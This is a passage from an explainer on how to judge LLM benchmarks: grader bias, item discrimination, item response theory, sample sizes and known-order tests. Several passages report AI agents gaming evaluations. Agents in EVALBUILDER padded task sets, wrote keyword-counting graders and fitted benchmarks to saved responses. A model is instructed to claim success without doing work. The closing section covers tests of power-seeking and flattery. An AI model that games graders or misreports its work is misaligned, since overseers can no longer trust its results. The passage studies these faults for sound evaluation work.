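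The simplest precaution is to choose a judge from a developer whose models are not in the test. When that is impossible, a panel of judges from several developers can reduce the bias. But judges share many mistakes, and Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine judges provided only about as much information as two independent ones. Awuni and colleagues found that changing the panel's make-up altered the outcome of 18.5% of comparisons between responses, relative to a panel with equal numbers of judges from all four model families.

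### Errors that shift scores and errors that change the order

Grading errors that shift every score equally leave the ranking intact, so the order changes only when the errors help some models more than others. Often both things happen at once, as two of the agents in *SWE-ABS* show:

| Agent | Original tests | Stricter tests | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 62.2% | 16.6 points |
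| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4% | 65.4% | 12.0 points |

The stricter tests lowered the scores of the top 30 agents by an average of 14.6 points, but the drops were unequal, so the order changed too. The weak tests had inflated TRAE's score by 4.6 points more than live-SWE-agent's. TRAE's lead of 1.4 points over live-SWE-agent became a deficit of 3.2, and it fell from first place to fifth while live-SWE-agent rose to first. The rank correlation between the old and new leaderboards was 0.82.

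Formatting habits can have the same effect. If a matcher rejects answers that end in a period, it penalizes only the models that tend to write one. An overall false reject rate doesn't show this, so a builder should calculate the error rates for each model separately. That takes many more human-graded responses, since a sample of 200 responses from ten models has only 20 from each.

A second grader can show which responses people should mark. Suppose one grader gives models A and B scores of 70% and 66%, and another gives them 81% and 78%. The second grader is more lenient toward both models by about the same amount, 11 points for A and 12 for B. If it gave them 75% and 80% instead, the differences would be 5 and 14 points, and the two graders would rank the models in opposite orders. People should then mark the responses on which the graders' verdicts differ, because those responses account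 for all of the difference in scores.

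## Measuring whether a benchmark separates models

A benchmark with correct reference answers and a reliable grader is still of little use for comparing models if strong and weak models get similar scores. To check this, a builder runs several models on the benchmark and measures how well each item separates them, and then how well the whole benchmark separates them.

### Difficulty and discrimination

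Suppose six models attempt a benchmark of ten items. The table gives their results on three of the items (1 is a pass, 0 a fail) and the number they passed of the other seven:

| Model | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Other seven items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| E | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| F | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

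An item's difficulty is the share of the panel that fails it. (Many papers report the share that passes and still call it difficulty, so a higher figure there means an easier item.) Its discrimination is the correlation, across the panel, between passing the item and the score on the rest of the benchmark. The rest score leaves out the item itself, because an item always correlates with its own result. For an item with only passes and fails, the correlation is

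*r* = (*M*<sub>pass</sub> − *M*<sub>fail</sub>) ÷ *s* × √(*p*(1 − *p*))

where the two *M* values are the average rest scores of the models that pass and fail the item, *s* is the standard deviation of all the rest scores, and *p* is the share of models that pass.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Average rest score of models that pass | 7.00 | 5.00 | 3.67 |
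| Average rest score of models that fail | 4.00 | none fail | 7.33 |
| Standard deviation of rest scores | 1.71 | 2.16 | 2.50 |
| Discrimination | 0.88 | none | −0.73 |

Item 1 is good because the three best models pass it and the others fail. Item 2 is useless for comparison because every model passes it. Item 3 is as difficult as item 1, but weaker models do better on it than stronger ones, which is a reason to check its answer key.

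Real benchmarks contain all three kinds. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) analyzed the results of 66 older models on 567 MMLU questions. One question had a discrimination of 0.84, while others were near zero or negative. MMLU-Pro, tested with 72 newer models, had a smaller share of questions with low discrimination, but a substantial share of its questions had become very easy.

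A small panel of models gives only a rough estimate of any one item's discrimination. If an item's true discrimination is 0.3, the estimate from ten models will be negative about one time in five. With 66 models, this happens less than one time in a hundred.

Some builders use a simpler index. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *IDGen*, an early method for generating items that separate models, sort the models by their scores on an item and compute

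index = (average of the top half − average of the bottom half) ÷ maximum score

If two models score 0 and 3 out of 3, the index is 1. If both score 0, the item has the highest possible difficulty but an index of 0. The index can never be negative, because it is calculated by sorting the models by their results on the item itself, so item 3 would get a 1. Sorting the models by their total scores instead gives item 3 an index of −0.33, which shows that models with lower totals did better on it.

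Asking a language model which items will discriminate would avoid the need to run a panel. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) tested this on reading questions whose discrimination among human students was already known, and found the predictions unreliable. Estimates based on the responses of many different models were better, but their rank correlation with the true values was only 0.231. An item that separates models may therefore not separate people, and vice versa.

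### Why an item separates only some models

Item response theory, a method from educational testing, puts models and items on one scale. Its two-parameter model gives the probability that a model passes an item:

*P* = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*a*(*t* − *b*)))

Here *t* is the model's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty and *a* is the item's discrimination. Difficulty and discrimination play the same roles as the fail rate and the correlation above, but they are different numbers. A program estimates *t*, *b* and *a* together from the table of passes and fails. Ability has no natural unit, so researchers often set the panel's average ability to 0 and its standard deviation to 1.

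A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty passes half the time. The item's discrimination, *a*, determines how quickly the probability of passing rises with ability. If *a* = 2, a model half a unit below the item's difficulty passes 27% of the time and a model half a unit above it passes 73% of the time. If *a* = 0.5, the figures are 44% and 56%. One of the steeper items in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) has an *a* of about 2.45.

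An item's difficulty is hard to estimate when the item barely separates strong models from weak ones. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) fits a slope and an intercept to each item and computes its difficulty as minus the intercept divided by the slope. With an intercept of 1, a slope of 0.05 gives a difficulty of −20, and a slope of −0.05 gives +20. A tiny change in the data can therefore make an item that looked trivial look impossible. A builder who averages difficulties should leave such items out.

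The amount an item contributes to the estimate of a model's ability is its information:

information = *a*²*P*(1 − *P*)

This is largest when *P* is 50%, because a pass or a fail is then hardest to predict. To get the information of a whole benchmark, a builder adds up the information of its items. The standard error of the estimated ability is 1 divided by the square root of the total. For a benchmark of 100 items that all have *a* = 2 and *b* = 0, this gives:

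| Model's ability | Chance of passing each item | Information per item | Standard error from 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.01 | 1.01 |

Two models with abilities of 0 and 0.5 score about 50% and 73% on this benchmark, which clearly separates them. If their successors have abilities of 2.5 and 3, they are just as far apart in ability but score 99.3% and 99.8%, a difference of less than half an item. The benchmark has become useless for comparing these models, although no item has changed. The same thing happens when models fail almost every item.

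Researchers who report a benchmark's discrimination or information therefore need to state which models the figure applies to. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) cautions that a benchmark's apparent information can depend on the ability level at which researchers calculate it. It also recommends reporting how certain the estimates are, including the probability that one model is really better than another.

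Since items vary so much in how informative they are, a few can provide most of a benchmark's information. *MetaEval* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the discrimination of items in five benchmarks using the results of 213 models. Items with high discrimination reproduced the full ranking better than the others did. In the best case, about 300 of MMLU-Pro's 12,000 items (2.5%) were enough to predict a model's full score with an average error of 1.2%. But a subset that reproduces the full benchmark's scores will also reproduce the errors that wrong reference answers cause in those scores.

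### Measures for the whole benchmark

If a builder has a trusted order for some models, the simplest measure of a benchmark is pairwise ranking accuracy, the share of model pairs that it puts in that order. Kendall's tau uses the same counts but runs from −1 to 1:

*τ* = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) ÷ all pairs

Without ties, pairwise accuracy is simply (1 + *τ*) ÷ 2. Spearman's correlation instead uses *d*, the number of places by which each of the *n* models has moved:

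*ρ* = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) ÷ (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Suppose the trusted order of five models is A, B, C, D, E:

| Order on the benchmark | Pairwise accuracy | Kendall | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B, A, C, E, D | 80% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| B, C, A, D, E | 80% | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| E, D, C, B, A | 0% | −1.0 | −1.0 |

The middle two orders each have two pairs of models reversed. Spearman's correlation is lower for the second of these orders because one model has dropped two places, and squaring the differences in rank gives large moves more weight.

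None of these measures depends on how far apart the scores are. Scores of 90.2%, 90.1% and 90.0% can produce a perfect ranking, but a slightly different set of items might reverse it. A builder should also report the spread of scores, such as their standard deviation or range.

*Reliability without Validity* (2026) ran the same 21 judge models on several tests of how well models grade responses. Their kappa values spanned 13.5 points on MT-Bench and 60.4 points on JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and nineteenth on JudgeBench. Narrow gaps between scores on MT-Bench explain some of such changes in rank, but MT-Bench also measures agreement with people's preferences, while JudgeBench measures objective correctness.

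A wide spread can also arise by chance. On a 100-item benchmark, equally good models with a true accuracy of 50% would typically score about 5 points above or below their average.

### How many items are enough

Suppose two models have true accuracies of 60% and 55%, and each takes its own random set of *N* items. The standard error of the difference between their scores is

√((0.60 × 0.40 + 0.55 × 0.45) ÷ *N*) = √(0.4875 ÷ *N*)

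To count as significant at the 5% level, a difference in either direction must be at least 1.96 standard errors. Setting 1.96 standard errors equal to 5 points gives

*N* = 0.4875 × (1.96 ÷ 0.05)² ≈ 750 items per model

With 750 items, the comparison detects the difference only about half the time, because the observed gap is as likely to fall below 5 points as above it. To detect it 80% of the time, the builder has to replace 1.96 with 2.80, which raises the requirement to about 1,530 items. Smaller gaps require far more, and if the accuracies were 60% and 59%, the first calculation would give about 18,500.

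Running both models on the same items usually reduces the number of items needed to detect a gap between them. Items that both models pass or both fail then add no noise to the comparison, so only items that exactly one model passes matter. If *u* is the share of such items and *g* is the gap in accuracy, the variance of the difference in scores per item is *u* − *g*². For example, if the stronger model alone passes 15% of the items and the weaker model alone passes 10%, then *u* = 25% and *g* = 5%.

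| Share of items that exactly one model passes | Items needed for a 5-point gap to equal 1.96 standard errors | Items needed to detect it 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 49% (results unrelated) | 750 | 1,530 |
| 25% | 380 | 780 |
| 9% | 135 | 275 |

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a common mistake in this calculation. Researchers take a formula for a single model's score and multiply it by 1 − *ρ*, where *ρ* is here the correlation between the two models' results. This gives only half the number of items needed, because the difference between two scores contains the noise of both. In the paper's example, the correct number is about 1,028 items.

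A builder can also have the models respond to each item several times. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), random variation in the responses was typically a larger source of noise than the choice of items. Averaging many responses per item can therefore let the builder detect differences between models several times smaller than single responses would allow. Only adding items can reduce the noise from the choice of items.

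These calculations also treat the items as independent, which generated items may not be. If a program produces 750 items from 50 templates, a model that can solve one item from a template can probably solve most of the others. The benchmark may then be only about as precise as one with a few hundred unrelated items, or even fewer.

### BenchBench: comparing the models that write the tests

In *BenchBench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) used these measures to find out which models write good benchmarks. They started with four existing benchmarks, in computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's beliefs. Some came in both English and Chinese, and some included images, making nine versions in all. They summarised each version's topics and terms, and six models wrote new items from these summaries, with quotas for topic, format, difficulty and the share of deliberately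 tricky questions. Two more models wrote items for the English computer science version only.

A panel of ten models (twelve for English computer science) then attempted the 16,669 items. The system discarded items that broke the format rules, could not be graded, seemed ambiguous or seemed to have a wrong key, which left 14,893. Zheng and colleagues calculated discrimination only on the remaining items that a program could grade by comparing answers.

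| Generator | Items discarded | Average discrimination of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.5% | 0.301 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.0% | 0.205 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 7.8% | 0.213 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.9% | 0.241 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 Flash | 12.6% | 0.209 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 14.1% | 0.189 |

Generators that had more items discarded tended to write items that separated models less well (correlation −0.62). Zheng and colleagues infer that many of the sets that seem hard do so because their items are invalid or ambiguous.

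That is plausible, but six generators are too few to establish it. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.95 to 0.38. Much of the pattern comes from GPT-5 mini, and without it the correlation is −0.15. For English computer science, with eight generators, the correlation is close to zero (0.04).

The share of discarded items is also an imperfect measure of how many were broken. Two people reviewed 146 items sampled from different generators and quality levels, and only five had a flaw that either reviewer considered fatal. Some of the discarded items were probably sound but impossible to grade automatically.

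Models' ability to answer questions correlated only moderately with their ability to write them, with a rank correlation of 0.37 that is even less certain because at most eight models did both. The best generator also varied by subject. Qwen3-Next came last overall but first in Chinese computer science, where its items had an average discrimination of 0.434. A builder should therefore try several generators on the intended subject rather than choose the model with the highest benchmark scores.

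### Hard items and broken items

The tricky questions in *BenchBench* show why a low pass rate is ambiguous. On the Chinese items that Qwen3-Next wrote about other people's beliefs, the strong models' accuracy was 62 points lower on tricky questions than on standard ones. The tricky questions may have exposed a real weakness, or some may have had faults that the filter missed.

Difficulty alone can't settle this, but the pattern of passes across weaker and stronger models often can. In this example, the first two items have the same difficulty:

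| | Weak models that pass | Middling models that pass | Strong models that pass | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard item | 0% | 10% | 50% | 80% |
| Item with a wrong key | 35% | 20% | 5% | 80% |
| Item that no model passes | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, built this distinction into the statistical model. They added a floor *c*, for guessing, and a ceiling *d*, the pass rate that even an extremely able model would not exceed:

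*P* = *c* + (*d* − *c*) ÷ (1 + exp(−*a*(*t* − *b*)))

A hard but sound item has a high difficulty *b* and a ceiling near 1, while an item with a wrong key has a low ceiling because more ability doesn't help a model match a wrong answer. When Land and Bikel estimated these parameters from the results of 114 models, the mislabeled items stood out by their low ceilings, not their difficulty.

A low ceiling can also mean that an item is sound but too hard for all current models. For the item in the last row of the table, the results don't show which explanation is right, so someone has to check the key or wait for a model that can solve it. Land and Bikel removed 1,685 of their roughly 21,000 items before fitting because every generative model had given the same answer to each, usually the correct one.

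### Two overall scores for benchmark quality

Researchers have also tried to combine several measures into one score for a benchmark. *Benchmark²* (Qian, Huang and colleagues, 2026) rated 15 benchmarks using 11 open models from four families. *Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rated 158 benchmarks using scores that developers had published for 117 models.

| | Benchmark² | Benchmark Health Index |
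|---|---|---|
| Data needed | Results on each item, from several sizes of the same model | Published total scores from at least three models |
| Separation of models | Standard deviation ÷ average score, adjusted for the share of pairs more than 2 points apart | Share of pairs that differ by more than 2% of the score range, and the spread of the middle 80% of scores |
| Other measures | How often a larger model fails an item that a smaller one passes; agreement with the rankings of similar benchmarks | Room left for improvement; use by strong models |

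Benchmark² calculates separation as

(standard deviation ÷ average score) × √(share of pairs more than 2 points apart)

Dividing by the average favors benchmarks on which models score low. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the models scored from 49% to 87%, and the benchmark's separation score was 0.16. IFBench, a test of following instructions, had a separation score of 0.31, although the models' scores covered a narrower range, from 11% to 32%.

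The second measure counts inversions, in which a smaller model passes an item and a larger one from the same family fails it. Qian and colleagues convert the inversion rate to a score of exp(−12 × rate), so a score of 1 means no inversions. SIQA, a test of social reasoning, scored 0.23, which means about 12% of comparisons were inversions. The measure can identify some faulty items, but an item that every model fails gets a perfect score because it produces no inversions.

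The overall score weights separation at 0.3, inversions at 0.4 and agreement with similar benchmarks (rescaled to run from 0 to 1) at 0.3. AIME 2024 came first with 0.79. It has only 30 problems, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 18 points either way, which the formula does not include. AIME 2024 also agreed least with similar benchmarks, perhaps because so few problems make its ranking of models unstable.

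Qian and colleagues also used separation and inversions to select about 35% of the items. The model ranking on these items had a Kendall's tau of 0.93 with the full ranking, compared with an average of 0.91 for random selections of the same size. The main gain was in stability, which measures how well rankings agree across repeated random draws of the items. It was 0.69 for the selected items and 0.59 for the full set.

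The Benchmark Health Index gives roughly equal weight to separation (33%), room for improvement (36%) and use by strong models (32%). Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, ranked first with a score of 0.68. GSM8K ranked 140th with 0.22, mainly because models have little room left to improve on it.

One part of the index's separation measure counts two models as different if their scores differ by more than a threshold. This works poorly on saturated benchmarks because the threshold shrinks with the range of scores. If three models score 95.0%, 95.5% and 96.0%, the range is 1 point and the threshold is 0.02 points, so all three pairs count as different. HumanEval, an old programming test, gets a perfect result on this part with four models. The spread of the middle 80% of scores partly corrects for this.

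More seriously, the index can't distinguish hard questions from wrong reference answers. If 30% of a benchmark's reference answers are wrong and no model matches them, scores can never exceed 70%, but the index counts the missing 30 points as room for improvement. The index also depends on which results developers choose to publish, and their reports often omit details such as the prompts.

To validate the index, Zhu and colleagues compared seven benchmarks widely regarded as saturated, which averaged 0.225, with five that still appear in reports on leading models, which averaged 0.605. This comparison is partly circular, because the index partly measures use by strong models. Zhu and colleagues call the result evidence of plausibility, not proof that the index measures quality.

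Neither score can replace checking the answer keys and the grader, because faults in them can leave the ranking of models much the same, as they did in FrontierMath.

The two scores also come from different sets of models. In Benchmark², the models scored between 27% and 71% on MMLU-Pro, and MMLU-Pro's separation score of 0.40 was the fourth highest of the 15 benchmarks. The Benchmark Health Index uses more recent and mostly stronger models. The middle 80% of their MMLU-Pro scores lie within about 14 points of each other, and MMLU-Pro ranks 57th.

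## Testing a whole benchmark with models of known strength and with trusted benchmarks

A benchmark can spread models' scores widely and still rank the models in the wrong order. To test the order, a builder needs some outside knowledge, such as a few models whose relative strength is already clear or an established benchmark whose ranking the builder trusts.

### The known-order test

Shahidi and colleagues built a known-order test into Benchmark Factory, their system for turning Meta's past code changes into benchmark tasks. An agent writes a database query that selects suitable changes, runs several models on the resulting tasks and compares their pass rates with an order that people set in advance. For four of the five benchmarks in the study, the order had three tiers, based on release dates and public results:

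| Tier | Models |
|---|---|
| Top | Claude Opus 4.7 |
| Middle | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Bottom | Claude Opus 4.5 |

The test compares only models from different tiers, which leaves five pairs. In each pair, the higher-tier model's pass rate must be at least 5 percentage points above the other's. Every pass rate must also lie between 10% and 85%, so that none is close to 0% or 100%.

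The 5-point margin is a compromise. Each benchmark has about 100 tasks, and if two models get different results on a quarter of them, the standard error of the gap between their scores is also about 5 points. Requiring a statistically significant gap would therefore reject most candidate benchmarks, including good ones.

In one candidate, Opus 4.7 passed 70% of the tasks and Sonnet 4.6 passed 68%. The agent rewrote the query to look for larger changes, covering three to six files and at least 50 lines, and the new query replaced 81 of the 96 tasks. The pass rates became 67% and 59%, and the candidate met every condition.

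When a candidate fails, the agent tries repairs in this order:

1. Rewrite the query that selects the tasks.
2. Change how the prompt presents them.
3. Fix technical faults in the system that runs them.
4. Inspect tasks that every model passes or every model fails, and drop any that are defective.
5. Move the pass mark, the score out of 100 that a response needs from the judge.

The first repairs leave the least room for tailoring the benchmark to the models. A new query changes the kind of task by a rule that anyone can read. Changing the pass mark only re-scores the same responses, and after enough tries, one pass mark may produce the desired result by luck.

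The agent may not change the grader or the expected order, because it could then pass the test by changing what the benchmark measures. Only evidence from outside the candidate justifies such a change. For example, Sonnet 4.6 did at least as well as Opus 4.6 under three graders and a check that ran the code, so the researchers put the two models in the same tier.

An early mistake shows why the pass mark comes last. Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the first benchmark because the system had an invalid identifier for it. The agent assumed the model was weak and lowered the pass mark from 80 to 60. Three models then scored within 1.2 points of each other, but the system still accepted the benchmark. The researchers later retracted the acceptance, and the agent now has to check that each model ran properly before it interprets the scores.

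### Whether the order holds for other models

This procedure is circular because the agent repairs a benchmark until four known models rank in the expected order. The repaired benchmark may therefore rank only those four correctly. If Opus 4.5 were bad at one kind of large code change, a query for such changes would produce the expected order without measuring general ability.

Four of the benchmarks also set aside a fifth of their tasks, which are never used to guide repairs. In the three cases with recorded results, the top model still scored above the bottom one on these tasks, although Sonnet 4.6 tied with the top model in one case. This guards against fitting the benchmark to particular tasks, but not against fitting it to the four models, because the same four are used here.

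Shahidi and colleagues therefore froze the finished benchmarks, drew new tasks and tested models and settings that had played no part in construction. They fixed the expected direction of each comparison beforehand:

| Comparison | Pass rates | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 | 65.8% and 60.5% | 5.3 points | 1.6 to 8.9 |
| Opus 4.7 at high and at low reasoning effort | 60.6% and 54.4% | 6.2 points | 2.2 to 10.2 |

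Each comparison covers about 550 tasks from all five benchmarks. Within the individual benchmarks, the model expected to be stronger passed more tasks in nine of the ten comparisons. In the exception, GPT-5.5 passed two fewer of 42 tasks than GPT-5.4.

This is good evidence that the benchmarks do not fit only Claude models. The GPT comparison is the weaker of the two because GPT-5.5 was also the judge and may have favored its own work. GPT-5.4 also produced no output more often, and on tasks where both models produced code, GPT-5.5's lead shrank to 3.9 points. The reasoning-effort comparison avoids the problem with the judge because both sets of responses came from the same Claude model.

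Both comparisons used only accepted benchmarks. They suggest that the repairs did no serious harm, but the candidates might have ranked these models correctly without any repairs. The results are also too noisy to validate any one of the five benchmarks.

The expected order can be wrong too. The team rejected one candidate benchmark that kept ranking a bottom-tier model above a middle-tier one. The tasks may have been poor, or the bottom-tier model may really have been better at that kind of work. A new candidate with a wider range of projects passed immediately, but the researchers had updated the tiers by then, so they never retested those two models.

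### Benchmarks that should fail

An acceptance test also has to reject bad benchmarks. To find out how often luck alone could produce the right order, Shahidi and colleagues took the results of Opus 4.7 at four levels of reasoning effort and treated them as four models. They shuffled the results within each task, so that no true order remained. Random draws of 96 tasks passed the test at most 0.22% of the time, or at most 1.4% when the simulation allowed five draws. With a margin of 3 points, the five-draw figure rose to between 3.3% and 4.9%. The real risk of passing by luck may be higher, because the agent sees the results before it chooses a repair, whereas the simulation drew tasks at random.

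A benchmark of 57 trivial tasks, each requiring a change of at most five lines in one file, also failed. The models passed 91–95% of the tasks, so their scores fell outside the required band and were too close together to meet the required margin.

The researchers then broke the grader in five ways. This required new runs on 52 tasks, with Opus 4.8 as the top model:

| Grader | Pass rates | Pairs in the right order by average score | Condition broken |
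|---|---|---|---|
| Normal judge | 64–73% | 5 of 5 | Margin |
| Judge with reference changes from the wrong tasks | 0% | 0 of 5 | Band and margin |
| Judge that reads only the agent's account of its work | 90–96% | 5 of 5 | Band |
| Judge that does not see the reference change | 90–100% | 5 of 5 | Band |
| Length of the response | 54–65% | 3 of 5 | Margin |
| Normal judge with a pass mark of 10 out of 100 | 98–100% | 5 of 5 | Band |

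The normal judge failed because two of the five gaps were only 1.9 points, or one task out of 52. Under the system's rules, a sample this small goes to a person for review. For this experiment, the researchers used a more lenient rule, fixed before re-scoring. A grader failed if it broke the band, or if it missed the margin and its average scores put at most three of the five pairs in the right order. The normal judge passed under this rule and all five broken graders failed. A strict 5-point margin is still unsuitable for a benchmark of about 50 tasks.

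More worryingly, three of the broken graders put every pair in the right order, so a correct ranking is weak evidence that a grader works. One of the three read only the agents' accounts of their work and never saw the code. It presumably got the order right because stronger models also write more convincing accounts. Only the score band caught these three graders, and a builder can move scores into the band by changing the pass mark. With a pass mark of exactly 94, the grader that never saw the code would have passed this check too. The real benchmarks used pass marks between 60 and 80.

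The known-order test also misses faults that lower every model's score equally. The engineers who reviewed the judge's verdicts on 30 tasks also rated 15 of the tasks as good, 9 as acceptable and 6 as poor. Four of the six poor tasks had unclear or incomplete descriptions.

A builder who has no models of known strength can deliberately weaken a model. In a small demonstration, Shahidi and colleagues instructed Opus 4.8 to make no changes and then claim success. Its pass rate fell from 76% to 0%.

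### Agreement with a trusted benchmark

If a trusted benchmark covers the same subject, the builder can run the same models on both and compare the scores. Yuan and colleagues did this for BenchMaker with 21 models. The correlation was 0.969 with MMLU-Pro, 0.931 with MATH and 0.946 with HellaSwag. The generator received only a general description of each subject, so its prompt contained no questions from the trusted benchmarks that it could reword.

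These correlations are not very impressive, because the 21 models varied widely in strength, from Vicuna 7B, a small model from 2023, to DeepSeek-V3, a far stronger one from 2025. Almost any sensible set of questions would rank DeepSeek-V3 first. When GPT-4o mini wrote questions from a simple prompt, without BenchMaker's checks, the correlation with MMLU-Pro was already 0.867.

A simple calculation shows how much the range of models matters. Suppose each model's score on the generated benchmark equals its score on the trusted one plus a random error. If the trusted scores have a standard deviation of *s* and the errors have a standard deviation of *e*, the expected correlation is

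*r* = *s* ÷ √(*s*² + *e*²)

If *s* is 20 points, a correlation of 0.969 means that *e* is about 5.1 points. With the same error, models that are closer together give much lower correlations:

| Standard deviation of trusted scores | Correlation |
|---|---|
| 20 points | 0.97 |
| 10 points | 0.89 |
| 5 points | 0.70 |
| 2 points | 0.37 |

The generated benchmark is equally accurate in every row. With this error, it would rank two models 20 points apart correctly almost every time, but two models 3 points apart only about two times in three. People who choose between leading models usually face small gaps, so a builder should calculate the correlation for models of similar strength as well as for the whole panel.

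A high correlation is also weak evidence that the reference answers are correct. In mathematics, Yuan and colleagues added their checks one at a time and had a judge rate the correctness of the reference answers, on a scale where the human-written benchmark scores 1. Having the generator check each step of its work raised this rating from 0.66 to 0.93, but the correlation with MATH rose only from 0.780 to 0.792. Later changes that made the hardest items harder raised the correlation more, from 0.851 to 0.931, while the rating fell slightly.

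Averaging can also hide disagreement. Shashidhar and colleagues used YourBench to imitate seven MMLU subjects from a few Wikipedia pages on each, for less than $15 in total. Average scores on the generated and original questions gave the same ranking (a rank correlation of 1), but there were only seven averages. Across the 56 combinations of model and subject, the ordinary correlation was 0.38.

Differences in difficulty between subjects may explain some of that weakness. If the generated anatomy questions are unusually hard and the astronomy questions unusually easy, the combined correlation falls even when the questions in each subject rank the models correctly. But the perfect ranking of averages doesn't show that the anatomy questions alone can identify the best model for anatomy.

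A generated benchmark shouldn't always agree perfectly with a trusted one. MMLU contains wrong reference answers, and some models may have seen its questions in training, so a generated benchmark without these faults should disagree with it somewhat. AutoBencher also rewards topics on which models rank in an unexpected order. A low correlation is therefore a reason to investigate, and a high correlation across a wide range of models rules out only major failures.

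### Agents that imitate an expensive benchmark

Agreement is even weaker evidence when the builder has tuned the benchmark to achieve it. In *EVALBUILDER*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well such tuning holds up by asking five agents to build cheap substitutes for two expensive benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work.

Each agent had up to 16 hours to write roughly 50 new tasks and a grader. It could see the scores and recorded attempts of seven models on the expensive benchmark, run those models on its own tasks, and revise the tasks and the grader any number of times. The researchers then collected new responses from these seven models and from three held-out models, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6.

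The table shows pairwise ranking accuracy, with the expensive benchmark's order as the trusted one. The "held-out" columns cover every pair with at least one held-out model:

| Agent that built the benchmark | Terminal-Bench, visible | Terminal-Bench, held-out | SWE-bench, visible | SWE-bench, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 62% | 75% | 50% | 68% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52% | 42% | 55% | 68% |
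| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 67% | 58% | 70% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 57% | 33% | 55% | 32% |
| GLM-5.2 | 38% | 58% | 55% | 59% |
| Average | 55% | 53% | 57% | 48% |

Random guessing would average 50%. The best result over all pairs was 69%, for Claude Opus 4.7's imitation of Terminal-Bench. A random order of ten models would score at least that high about 8% of the time, so one such result among ten is unsurprising.

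Accuracy was lower for held-out models in only half of the ten cases. It fell further and more consistently when the researchers replaced the visible models' saved responses with fresh ones, because the agents had fitted their benchmarks to the saved set. On SWE-bench, accuracy fell from 90% to 55% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash's benchmark and from 80% to 50% for Claude Opus 4.7's. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro's imitation of Terminal-Bench, it fell from 90% to 67%.

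Zhu and colleagues traced several ways in which this happened:

- **Too few useful tasks.** DeepSeek-V4-Flash picked nine tasks on which the visible models' scores fitted the target order. It then added 31 tasks on which those models all scored the same, which brought the total to the required minimum of 40.
- **A superficial grader.** For SWE-bench, GPT-5.4 wrote a grader that counted keywords and rewarded certain lengths. A text made of keywords, an empty function and padding still got a high score.
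- **Tasks without a grading rule.** In GPT-5.4's imitation of Terminal-Bench, the grader had no rule for some tasks and gave 0.1 to any answer that was not blank. One of these tasks asked for a function that merges overlapping intervals, and all ten models got 0.1 on it.
- **Old verdicts.** Claude Opus 4.7's grader stored a judge's verdicts under each model's name, without checking whether the response had changed. Some fresh responses could therefore receive grades meant for old ones.

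Submissions whose right grade is known would have exposed several of these faults.

In one run, requests meant for the visible model Kimi K2.5 went to Kimi K2.6, one of the three held-out models, so that model was not new.

The results support Benchmark Factory's ban on changing the grader, although the two systems differ in many other ways. They also show how hard it is to rank models of similar strength. Scores on DeepSeek-V4-Flash's imitation of SWE-bench were within 3 points of the real ones on average, but only 43% of the model pairs were in the right order, which is possible only because many of the real scores were close together. On six of the ten generated benchmarks, the models' scores were also spread less than half as widely as on the originals.

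### Tests of behavior

Some benchmarks measure how often a model flatters users or seeks power. Their items have no correct answer, and there is usually no agreed ranking of models to compare the results with.

One test compares generated questions with human-written ones about the same behavior. In 2022, Anthropic published about 24,500 multiple-choice questions on 16 topics related to AI risk. People wrote roughly a third of them and language models wrote the rest. If both parts measured the same thing, a model should respond similarly to each. But Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model, chose the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones, a gap of 63 points. Its average gap across the 16 topics was 23 points, and GPT-3.5's was 14.

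Questions from a newer generator reduced the average gap to 2–3 points, but only when the prompts also listed the subjects that the human-written questions covered. The gap therefore probably came from both the older generator and a different choice of subjects. It is not clear which set was closer to the truth, because the human-written questions contained errors too.

Another option is to create models whose behavior is known. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) did this in *Bloom* to validate a tool from Anthropic that generates behavioral tests. A researcher describes a behavior, and a language model invents situations that might provoke it. An agent then simulates the user and any software tools in a conversation with the tested model, and a judge rates how strongly the behavior appears, from 1 to 10. The main measure is the share of conversations rated 7 or higher.

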